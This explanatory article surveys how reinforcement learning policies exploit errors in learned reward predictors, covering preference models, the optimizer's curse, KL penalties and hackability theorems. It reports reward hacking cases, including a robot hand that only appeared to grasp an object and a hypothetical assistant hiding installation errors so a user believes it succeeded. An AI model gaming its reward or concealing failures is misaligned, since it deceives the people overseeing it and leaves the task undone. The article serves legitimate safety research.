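# How reinforcement learning policies exploit errors in learned reward predictors

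## What a reward predictor is and what counts as exploiting it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rule that produces this number. Engineers then ask people to judge a small sample of behaviour, fit a model, usually a neural network, to those judgements, and use the model to compute the reward for behaviour that nobody judged. This model is called a reward predictor, and the judged sample is its labelled set. The predictor makes mistakes, and because training moves the program towards whatever scores well, the program can end up neglecting the task in favour of behaviour that the predictor scores too highly. Researchers have seen this in Atari games and in both simulated and real robots.

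### A small task with a known reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a grid world as its running example, which also illustrates the basic terms. An agent walks around a grid containing rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and pushes objects by walking into them. The state is the arrangement of the grid at one moment, and an action is a step in one direction. The policy is the rule, again usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, for example ten steps. After every step the agent receives a reward equal to the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. If the agent pushes a diamond in at step six and leaves it there, the return is 5. If it also pushes a rock in at step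 nine, the last two rewards drop to zero and the return is 3.

Some rewards can be defined in one line of arithmetic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is unclear how to write a reward that works from the robot's sensor readings. Having a person give every reward is also impractical, because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward predictor uses a small number of human judgements to supply rewards for much more behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced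 a less elegant backflip.

To study how predictors fail, researchers often use tasks whose reward formula they know. They hide the formula from the policy and replace the human judge with a program that answers using the formula. They can then calculate both the true return of any policy, using the formula, and its predicted return, using the predictor.

### Three ways to fit a predictor

Regression is the most direct way to train a reward predictor. A judge gives each clip a score, and training adjusts the predictor to reduce the mean squared difference between its outputs and the scores. Christiano and colleagues found that predictors fitted to the exact total reward of each clip did much worse on simulated robots than predictors fitted to comparisons between clips, probably because rewards varied so much in size. On Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more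 than their sign, neither method won consistently.

Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people draw a curve of progress beneath a video of a robot arm, with a value between 0 and 1 for each frame. The annotators largely agreed on which frames of an episode were better than others but were often inconsistent about the overall scale, so the team did not regress on the drawn values. Instead, when an annotator drew one frame more than 0.2 above another from the same episode, the loss penalises the predictor unless it scores that frame at least 0.1 higher. The loss also penalises the predictor for putting a clear success or failure on the wrong side of a threshold.

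Where a task is simply done or not done, engineers can train a success classifier. The label y for a state is 1 or 0, the predictor outputs a number R between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy

−y log R − (1 − y) log(1 − R),

which grows without limit as the predictor becomes confident of the wrong answer. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, used this loss with a simulated robot arm. Labelling every moment of an episode is laborious, so they also studied a cheaper scheme that marks everything in a set of successful demonstrations as 1 and everything else as 0. Some of those labels are wrong from the start. The opening seconds of a demonstration show no success yet, and some of the unlabelled episodes did succeed.

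Preference labels ask less of the judge, who watches two clips and picks the better one. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues the clips lasted one to two seconds, and a contractor needed three to five seconds per answer. To turn choices into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. Write R̂(A) and R̂(B) for the predicted reward summed over clips A and B. Then

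P(judge prefers B to A) = exp R̂(B) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

Only the difference between the two sums matters. If the predictor gives B a total of 5 and A a total of 3, the formula puts the chance that the judge picks B at 88%. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the judge's actual choices, summed over all labelled pairs:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) log P(judge prefers A to B) + μ(B) log P(judge prefers B to A) ].

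Here μ is 1 for the clip the judge chose and 0 for the other, or one half each for a tie. In the example, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the judge picks B and 2.13 if the judge picks A. If the judge picks A, training moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs the judge could not compare, and they built in a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

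Because the formula contains only differences, the zero point of the predicted return is arbitrary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that if the judge sees everything and follows the formula exactly, the choice probabilities for all possible pairs of episodes determine the return up to an added constant. Adding a constant does not change which policy is best, so in this ideal case a policy would have no errors to exploit. A real labelled set has only a few hundred or a few thousand pairs, drawn from a small part of what a policy can do, and the network's output for the rest is a guess.

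### A few labels and thousands of episodes

The method needs few human labels only because engineers accept the predictor's guesses for the rest of the data. Konyushkova and colleagues worked with recorded datasets of around 8,000 episodes for each of four manipulation tasks. Depending on the task, they trained their predictors on either 16 to 47 episodes with a label at every timestep or 181 to 371 episodes labeled only as successful. The predictor then assigned a reward to every timestep in the recordings, and the policy trained on these rewards without moving the robot arm during training.

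Cabi and colleagues did the same on a physical robot, with a store of more than 400 hours of video from human operators, scripts and earlier policies. For each new skill, they had people draw curves for a subset of the stored episodes, fitted a predictor to those curves, and used it to rescore the whole store. Instead of using a fixed store, Christiano and colleagues had their policy keep producing new behaviour, and a person judged less than 1% of that behaviour. The policy therefore helped determine which situations the predictor had to score.

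A predictor with errors can still train a good policy. Konyushkova and colleagues found that their training method tolerated flawed predictors fairly well, and several of their policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. In early rounds on a physical robot, however, policies often learned undesired behaviour to which the predictor gave high reward. Cabi and colleagues called such cases "delusions". An error in the predictor therefore counts as exploited only when a policy gains reward from it.

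### When a high score counts as exploitation

A policy exploits a reward predictor when it gains predicted return through the predictor's errors, so that the predicted return overstates how well the policy does on the task. Defining this overstatement requires a comparison with another policy, because predicted and true return don't share a zero point and may be on different scales, so the difference between them for a single policy doesn't measure it.

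Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, supply one. They train one policy on the predictor and another on the true reward, and they score both policies both ways. The predictor has failed in their sense if two things hold:

1. The policy trained on the predictor has a low true return compared with the policy trained on the true reward.
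2. The predictor nevertheless gives it a higher predicted return than it gives to the policy trained on the true reward.

Suppose that in every labelled clip from the grid world, the only objects that reach the goal area are diamonds. A predictor that counts all objects in the goal area then matches every label. A policy trained on this predictor might keep one diamond and two rocks in the goal area for the last five steps, which gives a predicted return of 15 and a true return of −5. A policy trained on the true reward, which brings in only the diamond for the same five steps, has a predicted return and a true return of 5, so both conditions hold.

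The second condition rules out cases where the true return is low only because training failed. Reinforcement learning often fails because the agent explores too little or someone has chosen bad settings. Suppose the agent in the grid world never learned to push anything. Its true return would be 0, well below 5, so the first condition would hold. But its predicted return would also be 0, below the 5 that the predictor gives to the competent policy. The predictor would have ranked the two policies correctly, and the fault would lie with the training. Failed training can't explain a bad policy whose predicted return is higher than the good one's, because training is meant to find a high predicted return and it did. A stronger algorithm would not favour the good policy either, since that policy's predicted return is lower.

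The test can miss cases. A policy that leaves one rock in the goal area for three steps has a predicted return of 3 and a true return of −3, so it is exploiting the predictor's error, but it fails the second condition because it has not overtaken the competent policy. Passing the test is good evidence of exploitation, but failing it is little evidence that there is none. The test also needs a policy trained on the true reward, which does not exist for a physical robot when the true reward has no known formula. In that case, people have to watch the robot and count successes.

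Before applying the test, Tien and colleagues check the predictor on labelled pairs that it did not train on. High accuracy on these pairs makes it unlikely that a failure is due to too few labels, too small a network or badly chosen training settings. Predictors that got more than 90% of such pairs right still failed in three simulated robot tasks.

### Failures that look similar

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards depart from what its designer wants, and defines reward hacking as a policy gaining high reward from that departure. Both terms cover handwritten formulas as well as learned predictors. If the designer of the grid world had written the reward by hand as "count the objects in the goal area", the agent would still have shovelled in rocks. That mistake would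 have been visible in the code, whereas the learned predictor agreed with every label its makers had, so they could not have found its mistake by checking the labels. A few clips with rocks in the goal area might have removed it.

Tampering is an attack on the machinery that delivers the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists the parts an agent might interfere with: the human feedback, the observations that go into the predictor, the code that runs it, and the memory register that holds the result. In Super Mario World, for example, certain moves inside the game execute arbitrary code, so an agent could in theory use them to raise its own score. Everitt and colleagues use "reward tampering" in the same narrow sense and explicitly exclude the gaming of a reward function. In exploitation, or gaming, the machinery works as built but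 returns a wrong number. Leike and colleagues suggest a more accurate predictor as the remedy for gaming, and more secure software, hardware and feedback as the remedy for tampering.

A mistaken predictor is harder to distinguish from a mistaken human judge. In a case OpenAI described in 2017, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human evaluators thought the grasp was real and rewarded it. The predictor had learned their judgments correctly, so more judgments from the same camera would only have reinforced what it had learned. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the image so that the evaluators could estimate depth.

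Lang and colleagues formalise this with a judge who sees only part of what happens, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the clip with the higher expected return under that belief. They prove that, when each state always produces the same observation, training on even unlimited comparisons leads to a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks to the judge. In their example, a software assistant hides the error messages of a failed installation, and the user, seeing no errors, assumes it succeeded.

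The two-part test does not separate these cases from exploitation, because a policy that fools the judge can meet both conditions. Showing the judge the new behaviour does separate them. If the judge calls it bad, the predictor was wrong about the judge's preferences, whereas if the judge calls it good, the judge has misjudged the behaviour. Tien and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their main experiments by computing the preference labels from the true reward, so the labels don't depend on a judge who could be fooled.

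In goal misgeneralization, a policy behaves as though it were pursuing an unintended goal even though all its feedback in training was correct (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). The standard example comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They adapted a video game called CoinRun so that in training the coin, worth a reward of 10, always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, although the training reward had been for touching the coin.

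The two-part test does help here, because the reward function that trained the CoinRun agent also gives it a low score when its true return is low, so the second condition fails. The timing also differs, since exploitation can raise the predicted return during training, whereas the CoinRun agent looked faultless until someone moved the coin. The causes are more alike. In both cases, something correlated with reward took its place, and more varied training data can help. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour.

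*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two failures can also occur together, when a policy learns from a faulty reward and then also generalises badly. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. The same paper says tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization, while Everitt and colleagues treat it as a fault in the objective.

### Three kinds of error

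A policy can exploit three kinds of error in a reward predictor. The first is extrapolation error in states that nobody labelled. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that the agent keeps exploring after the feedback has stopped, so the predictor has to estimate rewards for situations it has no feedback on and may overestimate them. The second is reliance on a correlated feature, a property that accompanies high reward in the labelled set but does not cause it. The third is error on adversarial inputs, which contain a particular pattern, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes a network's output badly wrong. A policy cannot feed such a pattern directly into the predictor and, as the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues notes, would have to produce it by acting in its environment.

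One case can show more than one of these. The grid-world predictor relied on a correlated feature, the number of objects in the goal area, and the policy exploited this in a state that no label covered, where the goal area contained rocks. Tien and colleagues found the same combination in a simulated robot that feeds a patient. Their predictor had learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a small absolute distance. The two mostly agreed in the training data because hardly any clips showed the spoon behind the patient's head.

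## Why maximising predicted reward selects for errors

Even if a reward predictor's errors average out to zero, policies trained on it will tend to have predicted returns that are too high. Training selects behaviour with high predicted reward, and overrated behaviour is more likely to meet that standard than underrated behaviour of the same quality.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies with the same true return and keeps the one with the highest predicted return. The predictor's errors on these policies are independent and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Because the policies are equally good, the one the engineer keeps is the one with the largest positive error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues,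 2024) approximates the expected largest of n such errors as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations, or 3.24 for n = 1,000. The predictor therefore overestimates the chosen policy's return by about 3.2s on average, although its average error over all 1,000 policies is zero. With a million policies, the average overestimate would be about 4.9s.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied the same effect in decisions between alternatives of uncertain value. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that needs neither Gaussian errors nor equally good alternatives, only estimates that are right on average. Let C be the policy with the highest predicted return and B the one with the highest true return. Then

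predicted(C) − true(C) ≥ predicted(C) − true(B) ≥ predicted(B) − true(B).

The first step holds because B is truly at least as good as C, and the second because C scores at least as high as B. The last expression is the error on B, which averages zero because the estimates don't affect which policy is B. The overestimate of C therefore averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on how far apart the true values are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. When all three are equal, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With gaps of one standard deviation, it is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best alternative 73% of the time. With gaps of three, it is 0.07, and the chooser picks the best alternative 98% of the time.

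The overestimate also depends on how the errors are correlated. Overrating every policy by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, so only the part of each error that is specific to one policy affects the choice. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, this part has standard deviation s√(1 − ρ), so at ρ = 0.9 the overestimate among 1,000 equal policies shrinks from 3.2s to about 1.0s. Negative correlation increases the overestimate. If two equally good policies are each as likely to score too high as too low by a fixed amount, the selected policy's score is too high 75% of the time when the errors are independent and every time when they are perfectly negatively correlated.

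Policies that visit many of the same states probably share much of their error, which would make selection among them less misleading. But reinforcement learning repeatedly makes small changes to one policy in the direction that raises predicted return, rather than comparing finished policies drawn at random. If errors vary smoothly between similar policies, these changes can lead from a slightly overrated policy to a badly overrated one. An error that affected a single policy but not similar ones would be much harder for training to find.

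Overestimating a policy's return does not necessarily do harm. The winner among 1,000 equal policies is as good as the other 999, so it does not meet the first condition of the two-part test for exploitation. Selecting the policy with the highest predicted return can be useful even when the errors are large. Suppose the true returns also follow a Gaussian with standard deviation s, independent of the errors. The highest-scoring of 1,000 policies then has a predicted return about 4.6s above the average and a true return about 2.3s above it, compared with 3.2s for the policy a perfect predictor would select. Optimisation makes the policy worse only if the predictor overestimates some bad behaviour enough to rank it above good behaviour.

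Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards a prior expectation, more strongly the noisier the estimate is. Suppose policies of this type usually return 8, with a standard deviation of 2. One policy has an estimate of 10 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another has an estimate of 12 with an error of standard deviation 3. Bayes' rule reduces the estimates to 9.6 and 9.2, so the policy with the lower original estimate becomes the better choice. If all the errors had the same standard deviation, the correction would lower the engineer's expectations without changing the ranking. The correction therefore helps the engineer choose a policy only if someone knows where the predictor is less reliable. Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probability distributions may not be available.

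### How a KL penalty reweights episodes

Engineers often begin with a policy that already behaves sensibly, the reference policy, and penalise training for moving far from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the reference policy produces episode τ with probability p(τ) and the new policy produces it with probability q(τ), then

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) ln [q(τ) / p(τ)],

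which is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the penalty as common practice when engineers train language models on human preferences, partly because an unrestrained policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward predictor. Training then maximises

(average of R̂ under q) − β KL(q‖p),

where R̂(τ) is the predicted return of an episode and β is the price of moving away.

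The best q has a simple formula. Multiply the original probability of each episode by exp(R̂(τ)/β), then divide by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

q\*(τ) = p(τ) exp(R̂(τ)/β) / Z.

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for R̂, which gives R̂(τ) = β ln[q\*(τ)/p(τ)] + β ln Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β ln Z − β KL(q‖q\*).

Only the second term depends on q, and since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when q equals q\*. The number 1/β measures how strongly training optimises. If one episode scores d more than another, training multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by exp(d/β).

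Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use this formula to work out which kinds of outcome become more frequent, and their predictions held up in robot experiments. When 1/β is small, exp(R̂/β) is close to 1 + R̂/β. An outcome that began with share p(c) and has mean score m(c), in a population with mean score m, then has a share of about

p(c) × [1 + m(c)/β] / [1 + m/β].

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score exceeds the population mean, whether or not the outcome is a success.

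Suppose 20% of the reference policy's episodes are successes, 10% are failures that look like successes, and 70% are other failures. The predictor scores them 0.64, 0.70 and 0.20. The mean score is 0.34, so both successes and look-alikes should grow at first. The formula gives these shares:

| Strength 1/β | Successes | Look-alikes | Other failures | Mean predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.34 |
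| 3 | 39.5% | 23.6% | 36.9% | 0.49 |
| 8 | 52.3% | 42.3% | 5.4% | 0.64 |
| 30 | 24.8% | 75.2% | under 0.1% | 0.69 |

At a strength of 3, training has nearly doubled the success rate but more than doubled the rate of look-alikes. Both have so far replaced obvious failures, which soon run out. An outcome becomes more common only while its mean score is above the current population mean. The population mean passes 0.64 just before a strength of 8, and from then on look-alikes displace successes. Above a strength of about 35, the success rate is lower than before training, while the predicted return is still rising.

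Checking the predictor's accuracy beforehand might not reveal the problem. In this example, the predictor scores every success above every ordinary failure and below every look-alike. Seven in eight failures are ordinary, so it ranks a random success above a random failure 87.5% of the time. Luo and colleagues give the general formula, in which overall ranking accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of failure, weighted by how common each kind is.

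Look-alikes can become more common even when the predictor correctly ranks them below successes. If they scored 0.60 instead of 0.70, their share would still rise from 10% to 25% at a strength of 8. It would fall to 13% at a strength of 30, because successes would have the highest score.

With very strong optimisation, how common an outcome becomes depends less on its mean score than on its few highest-scoring episodes. Suppose that before optimisation, one episode in 1,000 is a bizarre failure with a score of 1.0. At an optimisation strength of 3, these failures make up 0.6% of episodes, and an engineer could easily miss them. At a strength of 30, they make up 98%. Yet the mean score of all failures, bizarre and ordinary, is far below average, so the rule for weak optimisation would have led us to expect fewer failures.

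The formula assumes that a policy can take on any distribution over episodes. A real policy chooses its actions but not how the environment responds, and it may be able to make some episodes less likely only by making certain others more likely. For example, a robot that picks one of two cubes to stack may be able to avoid the wrong cube only by stacking the right one. In such cases, Luo and colleagues compare the wrong stacks with the right stacks instead of with all episodes. The formula also gives zero probability to anything that the reference policy never does, but training can produce new behaviour. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first approximation when they retrain a whole network.

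### Stronger agents and flawed rewards

A more capable agent can find behaviour that a weaker one can't. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how capability affects what agents do when their reward is flawed. They wrote nine flawed reward formulas for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Because they wrote the formulas by hand instead of fitting a network to labels, the experiment is evidence about the effect of capability but not about the kinds of error that learned predictors make.

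Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the policy's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the task. Larger networks generally earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. The true reward dropped for five of the nine flawed reward formulas, and for four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size.

In one traffic task, the goal was to keep commutes short, but the networks were rewarded for high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge their cars onto a highway while slightly slowing the traffic there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the much more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck. An engineer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little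 reason to expect the larger ones to behave this way.

Other forms of capability besides size also had this effect. In Riverraid, the aim was to survive while moving smoothly, but the reward formula gave too little weight to smoothness. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agents finer control over acceleration, the flawed reward stayed roughly the same while the true reward fell.

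But greater capability does no harm when better play raises both the formula's reward and the true reward. In another version of Riverraid, the formula rewarded staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing.

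### Small errors over long episodes

Many predictors score every step, and their errors add up over an episode. Suppose finishing a task earns a real reward of 10, but the predictor gives 0.1 per step for doing nothing useful in a loop of states along the way. An agent that stays in the loop matches the reward for finishing after 100 steps and collects a predicted return of 100 after 1,000.

When an agent loops through the same states, the predicted reward has the same error each time, so the errors add up. If the errors at different steps were independent and averaged zero, most of them would cancel. The sum of 1,000 such errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has a standard deviation of only 3.2. Pan and colleagues cite a report of agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that kept circling along a poor path to collect a small reward repeatedly.

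Discounting limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Many algorithms multiply a reward that arrives after t steps by γᵗ, where γ < 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that loops forever to collect an erroneous reward of 0.1 per step has a predicted return of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the same as for a real reward of 10 received immediately. If the agent needs 50 steps to finish the task, the real reward is worth only about 6 at the start, so looping still has the higher predicted return.

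A related problem can arise even if the predictor gets every comparison right. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the two clips' total rewards. If both clips have the same number of steps, a constant added to the reward for every step cancels out, so the labels don't determine that constant.

If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless, since it adds the same amount to the return of every policy. If the agent can affect when an episode ends, the constant acts as a reward or penalty for each extra step. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing at step 50, and the episode otherwise runs for 1,000 steps. With a constant of +0.05, finishing has a predicted return of 12.5, while waiting until the end has one of 50. With a constant of −0.5, finishing has a predicted return of −15, while ending the episode at once, say by crashing, has one of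 −0.5. More comparisons between clips of equal length would not help, because the constant cancels out. Engineers can instead make every episode the same length or collect comparisons between episodes of different lengths.

### Rewards that are wrong but harmless

Some mistakes in a reward can't mislead training. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when a mistake could. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under a proxy, meaning any stand-in for the true reward, such as a learned predictor. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

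J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Otherwise, the rewards are unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom also gives no reward for the kitchen, but it is unhackable. The robot can score 2 on this proxy only by cleaning both rewarded rooms, which is truly worth at least 2, and a plan that scores only 1 is truly worth at most 2.

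This safety depends on the robot having only eight possible plans. Suppose it can also choose between plans at random. A robot that cleans both the attic and the bedroom 60% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, has an expected return of 1.2 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen gets 1 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward. The worse robot now scores higher under the proxy, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

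Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a set of policies contains an open set, roughly a region with volume in the space of action probabilities, then two rewards can be unhackable on the full set only if they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The set of all policies, including those that randomise, contains such a region.

The proof relies on the fact that expected return is linear. Let F(s,a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

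J(π) = Σ R(s,a) F(s,a),

so a policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If two rewards rank policies differently, either their surfaces cross or their returns increase in opposite directions. In both cases, from any point with some room around it, a small step in a suitable direction increases one return and decreases the other.

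Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when we consider only policies that the proxy scores as nearly optimal, because that set also has volume. A competent algorithm should end up with one of these policies. The theorem also applies to the set of policies that are almost but not completely deterministic, for the same reason. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided at least two policies differ in their visit counts.

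The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Its standard is also very strict, since two rewards count as hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference in true return is tiny or no training run would ever reach both policies. The definition also covers cases where the proxy gives excellent behaviour a low score, though training is unlikely to reach such behaviour. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, but say this is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur.

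### Low error on average and high regret

A reward predictor fitted to data will rarely rank every policy correctly, so engineers need to know how much its errors can reduce the true return. The usual measure is regret, which is the true return of the best policy minus that of the policy that training produced. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, ICML 2025) examines how regret relates to the predictor's error. Luo and colleagues cite it for the finding that low prediction error need not imply low regret after optimisation.

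The loop from earlier shows how a predictor with low test error can produce a policy with high regret. Suppose one test episode in 10,000 stays in the loop, where the predicted return is 100 and the true return is 0, and the predictor is exactly right about all the others. Its mean absolute error on the test set is 0.01, a thousandth of the reward for finishing the task. A policy trained on this predictor goes round the loop in every episode. It gets a true return of 0 when it could have had 10, so its regret is as large as if it had learned nothing. The test set includes each behaviour only as often as it occurred in the data, and training changes how often the policy produces it.

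The predictor's test error can bound the trained policy's regret. Let ε be the mean absolute error on the test episodes, and suppose the trained policy produces no episode more than K times as often as the test data do. The predictor's mean absolute error on the trained policy's episodes is then at most Kε. If the same K also holds for the best policy, and training has maximised predicted return, the regret is at most 2Kε, because it cannot exceed the overestimate of the trained policy's return plus the underestimate of the best policy's. A small enough test error therefore guarantees low regret, but how small it must be depends on K, which is 10,000 in the loop example. If no test episode had contained the loop, K would be infinite, and even a test error of zero would not have guaranteed low regret.

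In most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, the flawed handwritten reward also had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, but agents still exploited the difference between them.

### How much a restricted policy or a KL penalty helps

Nobody trains over all possible policies without restraint. In the grid world described earlier, a predictor that counts every object in the goal area is harmless if the agent cannot push rocks. Skalse and colleagues see limiting the set of policies and controlling optimisation as the practical ways to prevent hacking, short of giving up on reward maximisation. They also say that, with some care, hacking has usually been avoidable in practice so far.

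But their positive result for finite sets shows only that some harmless imperfect proxy exists. It does not make a particular learned predictor harmless, and the engineer would have to know which behaviour to rule out. The theorem also applies under a limit on KL distance if the reference policy gives every available action a nonzero probability. The policies close to it then still form a region with volume, so a predictor that isn't equivalent to the true reward is hackable there too.

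A KL penalty does limit the size of the damage. With scores between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's probability for any episode is at most exp(1/β) times the reference policy's. This puts a ceiling on K if the test episodes come from the reference policy. When 1/β is 3, the ceiling is about 20, so a test error of 0.001 on the reference policy's episodes means an error of at most about 0.02 on the trained policy's. When 1/β is 30, the ceiling is about 10 trillion, which is too high for the guarantee to be useful.

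Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much the average error can rise when the policy moves a given distance. If the predictor's errors all lie within a range of width w, the average error can rise by at most w√(KL/2). This limit is a tenth of the range at a KL divergence of 0.02 and the whole range at 2, where the inequality no longer excludes anything.

The penalty works best against behaviour that the reference policy almost never produces. To make an outcome with initial probability p the only outcome, a policy has to move a KL distance of at least ln(1/p). This minimum is 6.9 for the bizarre failure, which began at one episode in 1,000, but only 2.3 for the look-alikes, which began at one in ten, and 1.6 for the successes. A limit low enough to stop the policy from producing only look-alikes would leave little room above the 1.6 it needs to succeed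 every time.

Gentler training doesn't necessarily help with a common failure that resembles success, because a failure that scores above the population mean becomes more frequent as soon as optimisation begins. In the robot experiments by Luo and colleagues, such failures became more frequent at every checkpoint as KL distance increased, and they conclude that the reward itself has to change. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

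## Extrapolation to states with no labels

If no labelled episode contains a behaviour, a predictor can match every label and still give that behaviour any score. Leike and colleagues want predictors to be accurate on states the agent has never visited. They consider new states a worse problem for the predictor than for the policy, because more training can sometimes repair a policy if the predictor still works.

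### What the labels leave open

In a grid world where the reward depends only on the agent's cell, write n_A(s) for the number of times clip A visits cell s, and r̂(s) for the predicted reward of that cell. Preference labels affect the predictor only through the difference

R̂(B) − R̂(A) = Σ [n_B(s) − n_A(s)] r̂(s),

summed over all cells. A cell that no clip visits has a count of zero in every pair, so its predicted reward drops out of the training loss. The same happens to a cell that both clips in every pair visit equally often.

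Labels can also fail to determine the reward of cells that the clips do visit. Suppose every clip that passes through cell D also passes through cell E, once each, and both cells are truly worth 1. The labels then determine at most the sum of the two rewards, which is 2. A predictor that gives D a reward of 5 and E a reward of −3 fits just as well, and a policy that learns to stay in D gets a predicted reward of 5 per step but a true reward of 1. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version of this problem, in which spreading reward along an episode gives the same loss as putting the whole sum on the last step. It addresses the problem by penalising sudden changes in predicted reward between adjacent steps. If the clips visit D and E one after the other, the penalty favours 1 and 1 over 5 and −3, but it would still favour an equal split if D were truly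 worth more.

As noted earlier, unlimited comparisons between whole episodes would fix the return up to a constant, but they would not fully fix the reward for each step. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that they leave only two things undetermined, the reward for steps the agent can never reach and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is a function of the state that has the same value in all starting states. Over an episode these additions cancel, apart from a constant that doesn't affect how episodes rank. The result covers only the environment that produced the labels. If someone later opens a locked door, the agent can reach states whose rewards the labels never constrained.

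A model trained on a finite number of labels may pass tests on new data from its training range and still be wrong outside that range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) uses data from the sine function and from its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial. The two functions never differ by more than 0.007 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. The paper proves that when noise swamps the difference between two such functions, no test within the training range can distinguish them.

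### Straight lines beyond the data

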